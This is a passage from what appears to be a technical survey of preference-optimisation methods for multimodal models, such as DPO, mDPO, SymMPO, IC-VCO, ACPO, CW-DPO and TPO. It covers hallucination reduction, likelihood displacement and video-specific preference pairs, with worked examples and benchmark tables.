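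In the apple example, the correct starting weights are 0.40 for the "red" pair and 0.60 for the "green" pair, but the input-pair loss gives both pairs 0.5. The error is small at the more common $\beta$ of 0.1, where the missing term is only 0.11 and the correct weights are 0.47 and 0.53. It could be much larger for long descriptions if their rewards vary widely and the reference model describes one image far better than the other.

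One could try to estimate the term instead of dropping it. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, do this for text by training a second network $V$ to predict $\beta \log Z$ for each prompt. Their loss is the square of

$$r(x, y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero for every answer if both the policy and $V$ are right. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) avoids the second network, which it considers unstable to train, and estimates $Z$ from several scored answers to the same prompt.

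Both methods need a numerical reward for each answer, which preference pairs don't include. A low $\beta$ also makes it hard to estimate $Z$ from samples. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer once in a thousand times, with the same rewards as before and $\beta = 0.1$. The right answer then counts 22,026 times as much as a wrong one, and $Z$ is 23. But there is a 90% chance that a sample of 100 answers contains no right answer, which would make the estimate 1.

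### SymMPO: a right answer for each image

SymMPO avoids comparing images. It gives the second image its own right answer $y'$, and each image's right answer serves as the rejected answer for the other:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m, q, y) - \hat r_\theta(m, q, y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m', q, y') - \hat r_\theta(m', q, y)\big).$$

In the apple example, "red" should rank above "green" for the red apple and below it for the green one. Each comparison involves a single image, so $Z$ cancels. JoMPO, described in the previous section, later used the same swap.

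SymMPO and input pairs use the same four implicit rewards but compare them differently. SymMPO compares the two answers in each column of the apple table, and input pairs compare the two images in each row. If a method uses input pairs for both answers, the differences add up to the same total either way ($1 + 1 = 0.58 + 1.42$), because the leftover terms have opposite signs and cancel. At the first training step all pairs have a weight of 0.5, so the two approaches have the same gradient, and their gradients differ only as the weights change. mDPO uses an input pair for only one of the answers, so nothing cancels its leftover term.

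The full SymMPO loss also includes ordinary answer pairs, an anchor term and a penalty on the squared difference between the two gaps in log-ratios. The penalty assumes that the right answer should lead the wrong one by about the same amount for two similar images. That holds in the apples example, but not if one mistake is worse than the other.

The second image is the photograph in the dataset most similar to the first, according to CLIP. To create the answers, Qwen2.5-VL first describes each photograph in detail, and the reference model answers the question several times. DeepSeek-V3 then compares these answers with the description. It writes a good answer from the claims that agree with the description and a bad one from the claims that don't.

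The table compares three losses on LLaVA-1.5 with the same 21,400 images and questions. HallusionBench and AMBER show accuracy in per cent, and Object HalBench shows the response-level hallucination rate. Lower is better for the last two rows.

| Test | 7B: DPO | 7B: mDPO | 7B: SymMPO | 13B: DPO | 13B: mDPO | 13B: SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 44.6 |
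| AMBER, yes-or-no questions | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 | 69.2 | 83.8 | 84.9 |
| MMHal-Bench rating | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 | 2.65 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 39.6 |
| Object HalBench | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.4 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

SymMPO beats mDPO in every row, but on AMBER mDPO already achieves most of the improvement over DPO. DPO is clearly the best on Object HalBench. The SymMPO paper attributes SymMPO's weaker result there to the generated descriptions, which miss fine details, but DPO was trained on answers based on the same kind of descriptions.

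The swapped pairs also contribute less than one might expect. Removing them from the 7-billion-parameter run lowered AMBER accuracy only from 82.6% to 81.7%, and the MMHal-Bench rating from 2.89 to 2.53. Removing the anchor term lowered the scores more, to 79.5% and 2.39.

### IC-VCO: both images in one prompt

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, still compare images but put both in the same prompt. Their method, IC-VCO (in-context visual contrastive optimisation), adds an instruction such as "respond based on the second image". If the second image shows the green apple, "green" is the chosen answer and "red" the rejected one. Both answers follow the same images and instruction, so $Z$ is the same for both. The method also uses each example with the instruction pointing to the other image, and randomises the order of the images.

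Users often supply only one image, so the loss also includes ordinary answer pairs with a single image. Another term uses the two-image prompt as a teacher. It raises the single-image preference towards the two-image one, but only when the policy prefers the right answer with both images and does so more strongly than with one. The loss also has anchor terms.

Deng and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models that accept several images, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision. All methods started from a model fine-tuned on the chosen answers, as in OPA-DPO. The table shows the average score over five benchmarks (higher is better). "Generated" means an image generator created the second image from a text description, and "edited" means the second image is a modified copy of the first. S-VCO is an earlier method that uses input pairs in both directions.

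| Method | NeXT: generated | NeXT: edited | OneVision: generated | OneVision: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

IC-VCO has the best average in every column, by about 1.2 points on the first model and by 0.3 to 0.5 on the second. On the first model, about two thirds of its lead comes from one benchmark, BLINK, which tests basic visual perception. Some of BLINK's questions come with several images, so training on two-image prompts may help there whether or not $Z$ cancels. IC-VCO does worse on relations between objects. With edited images, it lowered the first model's accuracy on AMBER's relation questions from 74.5% before training to 70.5%, while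 plain DPO raised it to 76.2%.

### Edited images

SymMPO's most similar photographs can still differ a lot. One of its training examples pairs a green forest with rock ledges and an autumn forest with a fallen log. Such a pair is too easy for the same reason as a random photograph. Generated images have the same weakness, because a text description never fixes the whole background. Deng and colleagues therefore edit the original image, and change only one thing:

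1. QwenVL-Plus, a model that takes images, plans the edit. If the rejected answer contains a specific false detail, the edit makes that detail true. For the photograph of the two men in a boat, it might add the fishing poles that a model had invented. Otherwise, the edit changes something that the chosen answer mentions.
2. QwenVL-Plus rewrites the chosen answer to fit the new image, changing as few words as possible.
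3. Qwen-Image-Edit, an image editor, carries out the plan and keeps the rest of the picture in place.
4. QwenVL-Plus checks the result, corrects small errors in the text and discards failed edits.

The first kind of edit is useful because it makes the model's own hallucination correct for the second image. Saying "fishing poles" is then wrong for the first photograph but right for the second, which is almost identical.

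The process produced 19,453 examples from SymMPO's data, with a success rate of 91%. The average CLIP similarity between the two images was 94.7, compared with 72.9 for generated images. An edit takes about 14 seconds on one GPU, so the whole set takes roughly 80 hours. Only 828 of the edits change a relation between objects, and Deng and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the weak results on relations.

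Edited images improved the average score of every method in the table. The gains range from 0.08 points for DPO on the first model to 1.11 for DPO on the second. During training, the policy ranked edited pairs correctly less often than generated ones, as one would expect of hard negatives.

### Does the missing term matter in practice?

Deng and colleagues tested the mismatch by replacing the answer-pair loss with the input-pair loss in single-image training. The average score was 1.97 points lower with generated images and 0.56 points lower with edited ones. They attribute the drop to the missing term. The smaller drop with edited images fits that explanation, since the reference model probably does about equally well on two nearly identical images.

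But the test also changes the kind of supervision. The input-pair version never compares two answers to the same image, which is the comparison that matters when the model answers a question. It might therefore have done worse even with the correct value of $Z$. A second test has the same problem. It keeps both images in the prompt, and its loss compares one answer under the two instructions. This also lowered the score, but by less. A cleaner test would keep the input pairs and add an estimate of the missing term.

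The table of averages suggests that the term has little effect. mDPO drops it and SymMPO doesn't, yet their scores are within 0.2 points of each other in all four columns, and each is ahead twice. (To make the data comparable, Deng and colleagues ran SymMPO without its separate answer pairs.)

mDPO also beats plain DPO in all four columns, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, so the input-pair loss may be useful as a contrastive aid even if it isn't a correct DPO loss. However, mDPO also has an anchor term, which could account for the whole gain. Removing the anchor terms from IC-VCO lowered its score on the first model from 63.35 to 61.15, by far the largest drop in that set of tests.

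Wang and colleagues also tested the input-pair loss and the anchor separately. Adding only the input-pair loss to DPO raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench rating from 2.28 to 2.50 and lowered its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 44.3% to 34.3%. Adding only the anchor had a smaller effect on both, lowering the hallucination rate to 40.3%.

In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) train on input pairs without an anchor or answer pairs. The rejected images are blurred, pixelated or edited copies. Their test, ViLP, has 600 combinations of image and question in which the obvious answer is wrong, such as a picture of a ring-shaped football with a question about the ball's shape. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 29.7% correctly before training, 31.3% after DPO on answer pairs and 34.2% after training on input pairs. DPO on answer pairs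 with the same kinds of altered images reached 31.0%, 19 questions fewer than training on input pairs, so the gain doesn't come merely from seeing such images in training.

Luo and colleagues also defend their loss by proving that it is an upper bound on the RLHF loss. Lowering the bound limits how high the RLHF loss can be, but the two losses can have their minima at different policies, so the proof does not answer the objection about $Z$.

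Swapped answer pairs avoid the problem if the second image has a correct answer of its own, but they require writing that answer, and some rejected images don't have one. The SymMPO paper compared SymMPO and mDPO with five kinds of second image. SymMPO did better with similar, cropped, noisy and generated images. mDPO did better with completely black images, which have no meaningful second answer for SymMPO to learn from.

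## Why the preferred answer can become less likely

The anchor terms that added 2.2 points to IC-VCO's score address a weakness of DPO unrelated to $Z$. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and defines it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers when training has lowered the loss.

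Take the broccoli photograph again, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reference model, but a different policy:

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (no fork) | −40 | −45 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Rejected (fork) | −38 | −53 | −15 | −1.5 |

The margin is 1.0 and the loss is 0.313, lower than the 0.437 in the original example, where the chosen answer's log-probability had risen to −37. Yet the chosen answer is now about 150 times ($e^5$) less likely than before training, and the rejected answer is over 3 million times less likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so other answers must have gained what these two lost, but the loss doesn't show which ones.

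### How both answers can fall

The DPO gradient contains a push that raises the chosen answer, so it may seem odd that the answer can fall. The reason is that both answers depend on the same weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. To a first approximation, a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes these log-probabilities in proportion to

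$$\text{chosen: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large if the weight changes that make one answer more likely also make the other more likely. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the product is 5. The log-probability of the chosen answer then changes by 4 − 5 = −1, and that of the rejected answer by 5 − 9 = −4. Both answers become less likely, but the gap between them grows by 3, so the loss falls.

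The chosen answer's probability can fall only if the rejected answer has the larger gradient. This is common when the chosen answer is already likely, because the gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as its probability approaches one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) illustrates the imbalance with a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so a small decrease in the rejected answer's probability improves the loss four times as much as an equal increase in the chosen answer's.

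Razin and colleagues use a similar expression to give each pair a score that predicts whether it will cause the problem. They replace each gradient with the sum of the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. They trained text models on groups of 512 pairs that differed in score. The higher the scores, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, and with low-scoring pairs it rose.

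The preferred answer's probability can fall even when training uses one prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues asked small text models whether they agreed with a statement, and trained them to prefer "No" over "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors in the model's output layer. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common, and moving along the remaining direction can make a word with the opposite meaning more likely.

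This can also happen in ordinary training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to raise it. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers also raised it, but by less.

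### Does an image make it worse?

Several groups have seen the preferred answer become less likely during multimodal training. Wang and colleagues saw this under DPO, which is why they added mDPO's anchor term. Yang and colleagues saw it too and found that it hurt the model's results. In *LeanPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a video model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, with the text model Llama 3. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fell more steeply in the video model. They suggest that video requires more of a model's capacity, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show this.

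Huang and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards of InternVL3 during DPO on their 320,000 private pairs. The chosen reward rose at first, then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. They describe this as likelihood displacement. The chosen answers did become less likely after the early peak, but a final reward of +2 means that they were still more likely than under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, their average log-ratio was about +20.

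Huang and colleagues give two reasons why the problem should be worse with images. The first is that the chosen and rejected answers often share most of their words, including correct descriptions of the image. Lowering the rejected answer's probability could then also make the model less confident in these correct words. Some of their pairs overlap in this way because they made the rejected answer by cutting off the chosen one and having the model continue it.

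When the preferred and rejected answers open with the same words, those words cancel in the DPO gradient, so training can make them less likely only indirectly, through the shared weights. After the answers first differ, the loss raises the probability of a shared word such as "boat" in the preferred answer and lowers it in the rejected one. These effects may largely cancel, or the decrease may be larger. In Razin and colleagues' text experiments, edit distance, which measures overlap by counting the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict how far the preferred answer's probability fell. Their own score did, and it tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer. Adding errors to create a rejected answer often lengthens it, as in POVID, so such pairs may carry more risk, but none of these studies tested this with images.

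The second reason is that the lost probability may go to answers favoured by the language prior. If the correct description of the boat becomes less likely, a description with fishing poles is an obvious candidate to replace it. Huang and colleagues support this with measurements of attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. In a representative case, the DPO model's attention shifted from the image to the preceding text as its answer grew longer. Their own method kept 4.66% more attention on the image on average. These measurements are consistent with the idea but don't show where the probability went. A more direct test would list the words that gain probability during training, as Razin and colleagues did for text, and check whether the model also favours those words without the image.

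### An anchor for the chosen answer

mDPO adds a loss that depends on the chosen answer alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \delta\right).$$

Wang and colleagues set the anchor value $\delta$ to 0 and say that the term forces the chosen answer's implicit reward to be positive, but it only encourages this. In the example above, the anchor loss rises from 0.693 to 0.974 as the chosen answer falls to −45. Adding the DPO loss gives a total of 1.287, which is still lower than the 1.386 at the start of training. With the anchor term, however, the policy would do better to widen the gap by raising the chosen answer by 5 and lowering the rejected one by 5, which would give the same DPO loss but a total of only 0.787.

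The anchor's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(\delta - \hat r_\theta(m, q, y_w))$. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.62 in the example, where the weight of the DPO pair has dropped to 0.27. The total push on the chosen answer is therefore 0.89, compared with 0.27 against the rejected one. The anchor keeps pushing after the reward becomes positive, but more weakly as the reward grows.

Wang and colleagues' ablation on Bunny is easy to misread because it labels each row by what they removed. Arranged by what remained, the MMHal-Bench ratings are:

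| | Without anchor | With anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs only | 2.28 | 2.36 |
| Answer pairs and input pairs | 2.50 | 2.96 |

The anchor adds 0.46 when the loss includes input pairs but only 0.08 when it doesn't. This may be because the input-pair loss is also relative. The policy can lower it by making the chosen answer less likely with both images, as long as its probability falls further with the damaged one. The anchor discourages this. The size of the difference is uncertain because the results come from one small model and 96 questions.

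Adding more anchors didn't clearly help. One that pushes the rejected answer's reward below zero gave a rating of 2.98, and adding another for the damaged image lowered it to 2.85.

The anchor mattered more in a test with audio. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) reports that removing it lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 64.0%, the largest drop for any of mDPO's three terms. The test was multiple-choice with single-letter answers, so the anchor worked much like supervised training on the correct option.

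A common alternative is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)$, with a small weight. Its gradient with respect to the log-probability is constant, whereas the anchor's gradient shrinks as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises.

### A weaker push against the rejected answer

Huang and colleagues leave the chosen answer's term as it is and scale down the rejected answer's. Their method, ACPO (asymmetric constrained preference optimisation), uses the loss

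$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat\alpha\, \hat r_l\big), \qquad \hat\alpha = \operatorname{clamp}\left(\frac{\hat r_w - \tau}{\hat r_l},\, 0,\, 1\right), \qquad \tau = \delta\big(|y_w| + |y_l|\big).$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers, and $\tau$ is a target margin that grows with their combined length. The target per token is $\delta$, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.1. Because their rewards include $\beta = 0.1$, this corresponds to making each token $e$, or 2.7, times as likely, although they interpret it as a factor of $e^{0.1}$, or 1.1. The clamp replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. In the experiments, they used narrower limits of 0.3 and 0.95.

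Training treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant, so the gradient is

$$-\sigma\big(\hat\alpha\, \hat r_l - \hat r_w\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \hat r_w - \hat\alpha\, \nabla_\theta \hat r_l\big).$$

For two 40-token answers, the target is 8. In the example with rewards of −0.5 and −1.5, the fraction is 5.67, so the clamp sets $\hat\alpha$ to 1 and the loss is the same as in DPO. If the rewards reach +2 and −10, the margin of 12 exceeds the target, so $\hat\alpha$ falls to 0.6 and the push against the rejected answer is 40% weaker than the push for the chosen one.

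But by that point the pair has almost no effect on training. Whenever $\hat\alpha$ lies between the limits, $\hat r_w - \hat\alpha\, \hat r_l$ equals $\tau$ exactly, so the gradient's weight is $\sigma(-8)$, or 0.0003. The method probably works in other ways. Huang and colleagues describe computing $\hat\alpha$ per batch, so pairs with small margins, which still have noticeable gradients, can also receive a lower coefficient. The upper limit of 0.95 also weakens the push against rejected answers from the start of training.

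If the rejected answer's reward is positive, the formula can push least against that answer just when it has become more likely. With rewards of +0.2 and +0.1, for example, the margin is far below the target, but the fraction is negative, so $\hat\alpha$ drops to its lower limit. Huang and colleagues restrict their analysis to negative rejected rewards, which they say are the usual case.

In training, the chosen reward settled near +10 with ACPO, compared with +2 with DPO, and the margin was about 30 instead of 27. The table shows test scores for InternVL3, where higher is better. *DPO-Shift* (2025) is an earlier method with a fixed coefficient, which was 0.95 in these runs.

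| Test | 14B: before | 14B: DPO | 14B: DPO-Shift | 14B: ACPO | 8B: before | 8B: DPO | 8B: DPO-Shift | 8B: ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 88.5 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 69.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| OCRBench v2 | 45.6 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 48.0 |

On POPE and RealWorldQA, ACPO mainly avoids the drop in scores that DPO causes, and its scores are at most one point higher than before training. The gains are larger on MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the 14-billion-parameter model scored 48 before training, 50 with DPO and 57 with ACPO. For that model, the fixed coefficient did almost as well as ACPO on POPE and equally well on RealWorldQA, but it didn't help the smaller model. Since the training data are private, other researchers can't repeat the comparison exactly.

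*GAW-PO* (2026), a method for text models, applies a similar idea to individual tokens. It gives less weight to tokens in the rejected answer if suppressing them would interfere with the chosen answer.

### Rejected answers that are already unlikely

CW-DPO (cooling-weighted DPO), a method presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, targets rejected answers that the model would hardly ever write. Zhang, Cai and colleagues call these easy negatives in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*. DPO still gives a pair with an easy negative the usual starting weight of 0.5.

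Lowering the probability of an unlikely word mostly raises that of the most likely word. Suppose that after "Two men are", the model gives "fishing" a probability of 60%, "sitting" 39% and "swimming" 1%. Lowering the log-probability of "swimming" by one gradient step of size 1 on the raw scores changes these to 65%, 34% and 0.2%. The correct word, "sitting", has lost probability to the hallucination, "fishing", although the step was only meant to suppress "swimming". Zhang, Cai and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. If "sitting" is the chosen word at the same position, DPO's upward push more than makes up for the loss. DPO makes no such direct correction later in the rejected answer, after the two texts have diverged.

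CW-DPO has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning with an extra term for the rejected answers:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)\big),$$

with both log-probabilities averaged over the batch. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term and $C$ sets a threshold. Zhang, Cai and colleagues say that this term keeps rejected answers from becoming too unlikely. The printed formula does something else. It pushes rejected answers down while their average log-probability is above $-C$, then stops. So it limits how long the term pushes against them, but nothing in it raises their probability.

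The second stage uses the resulting model as the reference model and multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a cooling weight:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - w_c\, \hat r_l\big), \qquad w_c = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell_l - \ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{s}\right).$$

Here $\bar\ell_l$ is the policy's average log-probability per token for the rejected answer, $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}$ sets what counts as easy, and $s$ sets how gradual the transition is. For illustration, if $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}} = -3$ and $s = 1$, a rejected answer with an average token probability of 37% has a cooling weight of 0.88, and one at 0.7% has a weight of 0.12. If the weight reaches 0, the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\hat r_w)$, which is mDPO's anchor term with $\delta = 0$. ACPO's loss also becomes this term when $\hat\alpha = 0$. Both methods therefore move gradually from DPO towards an anchor, but the shift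 depends on a different signal in each.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL using rejected captions that GPT-4o made by slightly altering good ones. CIDEr measures how closely captions match those written by people, and MMMU and MMBench test general question answering. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Training | CIDEr | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
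| None | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Second stage only | 137.6 | 71.8 | 86.3 |
| First stage only | 140.7 | 72.9 | 86.7 |
| Both, with a constant cooling weight | 141.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
| Both | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

The full method scores best, but the adaptive cooling weight adds only 1.0 to 1.3 points over a constant one. The first stage alone has a higher CIDEr score than DPO, PPO or any other rival method in the comparison, so much of the gain comes from the fine-tuning.

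Another experiment compared the second stage of CW-DPO with plain DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model. After DPO, the most likely token often had a probability above 80%, while with CW-DPO it stayed around 50% to 60%. The calibration error, which measures the mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with DPO and stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 with CW-DPO. These results support the claim that DPO makes the model overconfident, but they don't show whether the chosen answers became less likely, because the measurements cover the model's predictions in general.

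### When the fall is harmless

The chosen answer is only one wording, so it can become less likely without harm if the probability moves to equally good answers. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely included "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space in front. In the boat example, "Two men sit in a small boat" could likewise replace "Two men are sitting in a small boat". A fall may even be useful if the chosen answer itself contains a hallucination, as chosen answers in RLAIF-V can.

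The likelihood of the chosen answers should also fall somewhat if the reference model was fine-tuned on them, as *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) explains. The average log-ratio over answers that the reference model writes equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy differs from the reference model. If the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model writes, their average log-ratio should therefore fall too. In the paper's experiments, the chosen answers' implicit rewards declined after such fine-tuning but stayed above zero without it. OPA-DPO fine-tunes on its chosen answers, so this may explain some of the fall that Yang and colleagues observed.

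Keeping the chosen answers as likely as possible isn't a good goal in itself. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained text models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related losses. The models that gave the chosen answers the highest probability did not reliably win the most comparisons against other models. A slightly lower probability tended to make the outputs more varied and to help on new prompts, while a higher probability was associated with better recall of facts. This link with factual recall could matter for image descriptions, where accuracy is usually more important than variety, but the experiments didn't include images.

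Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that the fall in the chosen answer's probability has become harmful, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. One is a drop in the entropy among these tokens, which means probability is concentrating on fewer of them. If this happens during the fall, other words are probably becoming more likely instead. The other is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random. Both signs take little computation to monitor during training, and neither requires a judge model.

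## Video: pairs about order, events and time

A single frame can't show some facts about a video, such as which of two events came first, how long something lasted or what caused it. For example, a frame of a half-open door doesn't show whether someone is opening or closing it. Video also takes more compute and annotation time, because more frames mean more tokens to process for the reference scores (see the section on the reference model), and an annotator has to watch the whole clip before judging an answer. The next section covers the problems that soundtracks raise.

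Video models often miss events or get their order wrong. *TEMPLE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2-VL-7B's descriptions of 19 videos with lists of events made by hand. The descriptions covered only 35% of the real events, and about a quarter of the events they mentioned were wrong. *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rearranged the steps in instructional videos and asked models which order they had seen. With four options, GPT-4o was right 67.1% of the time on the original videos but 16.8% on the rearranged ones, below the 25% expected from guessing. It showed a language prior about time: for 82.3% of the questions it had answered correctly on the original videos, it picked the usual order of the steps when they were rearranged.

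### A judge that never sees the video

In 2024, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, presented LLaVA-Hound-DPO, which they describe as the first successful use of DPO on a video model. They started from Video-LLaVA, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and first trained it further on captions and instructions. To judge answers cheaply, they replaced the video with text:

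1. GPT-4V writes a detailed caption from ten frames spread evenly over the video.
2. The model answers each of 20,000 questions six times.
3. ChatGPT reads the question, a good answer and the caption, and rates each of the model's answers from 1 to 5.
4. An answer rated 3 or higher becomes the chosen one, and an answer rated below 3 the rejected one. If all six fall on the same side, the method drops the question.

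This produced about 17,000 pairs. The judging cost less than $20, compared with the $3,000 spent on human comparisons for LLaVA-RLHF. (The $20 doesn't include the captions, which GPT-4V wrote for 900,000 videos.)

ChatGPT can check an answer only against the caption, which may miss events. In a one-minute video, ten frames are about six seconds apart, so someone could open and close a door between two of them. ChatGPT may then treat a correct answer about the door as a hallucination, and DPO would teach the model not to report it. When Zhang, Gui and colleagues had GPT-4V judge the same answers from the frames, it agreed with ChatGPT on which answer was better in just over 70% of cases, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

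DPO raised the model's average accuracy on three sets of short questions from 62.6% to 70.8%. ChatGPT also marked these tests, so part of the gain may reflect ChatGPT's preferences. The model did worse than the original Video-LLaVA on questions about events. *VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's accuracy was 33.3% on the yes-or-no part of EventHallusion, a test of hallucinated events, compared with 45.9% for Video-LLaVA.

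### One clip, two kinds of pair

Suppose a clip shows someone opening a door and then closing it, and the question is what the person does. An answer pair keeps the clip and contrasts "opens the door, then closes it" with "closes the door, then opens it". An input pair keeps the first answer and contrasts the original clip with a rejected version whose two halves are swapped, so the door starts open, closes and opens again.

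Suppose the reference model ignores the order. With either clip, it gives the first answer a log-probability of −6 and the second −9, because people usually open a door before they close it. Training on the answer pair might change these to −5 and −11, again with either clip. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then $0.1 \times (1 + 2) = 0.3$. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554, although the policy has learned nothing from the video.

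The input-pair loss, described in the section on pairs that differ in the image, would still be 0.693, because the first answer's log-ratio is +1 with both clips. To lower the loss, the policy has to distinguish between the clips. If the first answer's log-probability is −5 with the original clip and −9 with the swapped one, the log-ratios are +1 and −3, the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.513.

A clip of a door opening and then closing shows the same sequence when played backwards, because each action looks like the other in reverse. The reversed clip would therefore not be usable as the rejected video.

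### Rejected answers from missing or rearranged clips

A model is more likely to make mistakes about a video if it hasn't seen the relevant part. *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make answer pairs without human labels. Its method, TPO, captions the frames of a video segment and has GPT-4o-mini write questions from the captions. The chosen answer is the one the model gives when it sees the segment's frames, and the rejected answer is the one it gives when it sees only some of them or frames from elsewhere in the video.

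Those few frames may still be enough for a good answer, so GPT-4o-mini uses the captions to remove pairs in which the rejected answer is better, the chosen answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus a fine-tuning term on the chosen answers.

Li, Wang and colleagues made 10,000 pairs for LongVA-7B, an open model for long videos. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The third row shows the results of applying the LLaVA-Hound recipe to the videos used for TPO.

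| Training | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| DPO with the LLaVA-Hound recipe | 52.6 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
| TPO | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

TPO also raised the Video-MME score of a stronger model, LLaVA-Video-7B, from 63.3% to 65.6%, but it raised the model's MLVU score by only 0.3 points. Despite its name, the method mainly teaches a model to find the relevant part of a video, much like the first stage of LongVPO. The pairs don't specifically target the order of events.

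TEMPLE targets the order of events. All its preference pairs use one task, describing a whole video in detail. The model captions the video clip by clip and then combines the captions into one description, which becomes the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, the method removes some of the captions, shuffles them or reverses their order before the model combines them. DPO scores both answers with the intact video.

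Li, Li and colleagues started with 47,112 videos and kept 2,195 that had several distinct scenes. From these they made 25,540 pairs at four levels of difficulty. When removing captions, the easiest level keeps one in sixteen and the hardest keeps half. Training goes from easy to hard. In a test with one level at a time, the easier pairs gave better results, perhaps because the model could hardly follow the order of events at first. (The rule for shuffling has a gap. At the easiest level it keeps blocks of about 16 clips together, so a video with 16 clips or fewer has nothing to shuffle.)

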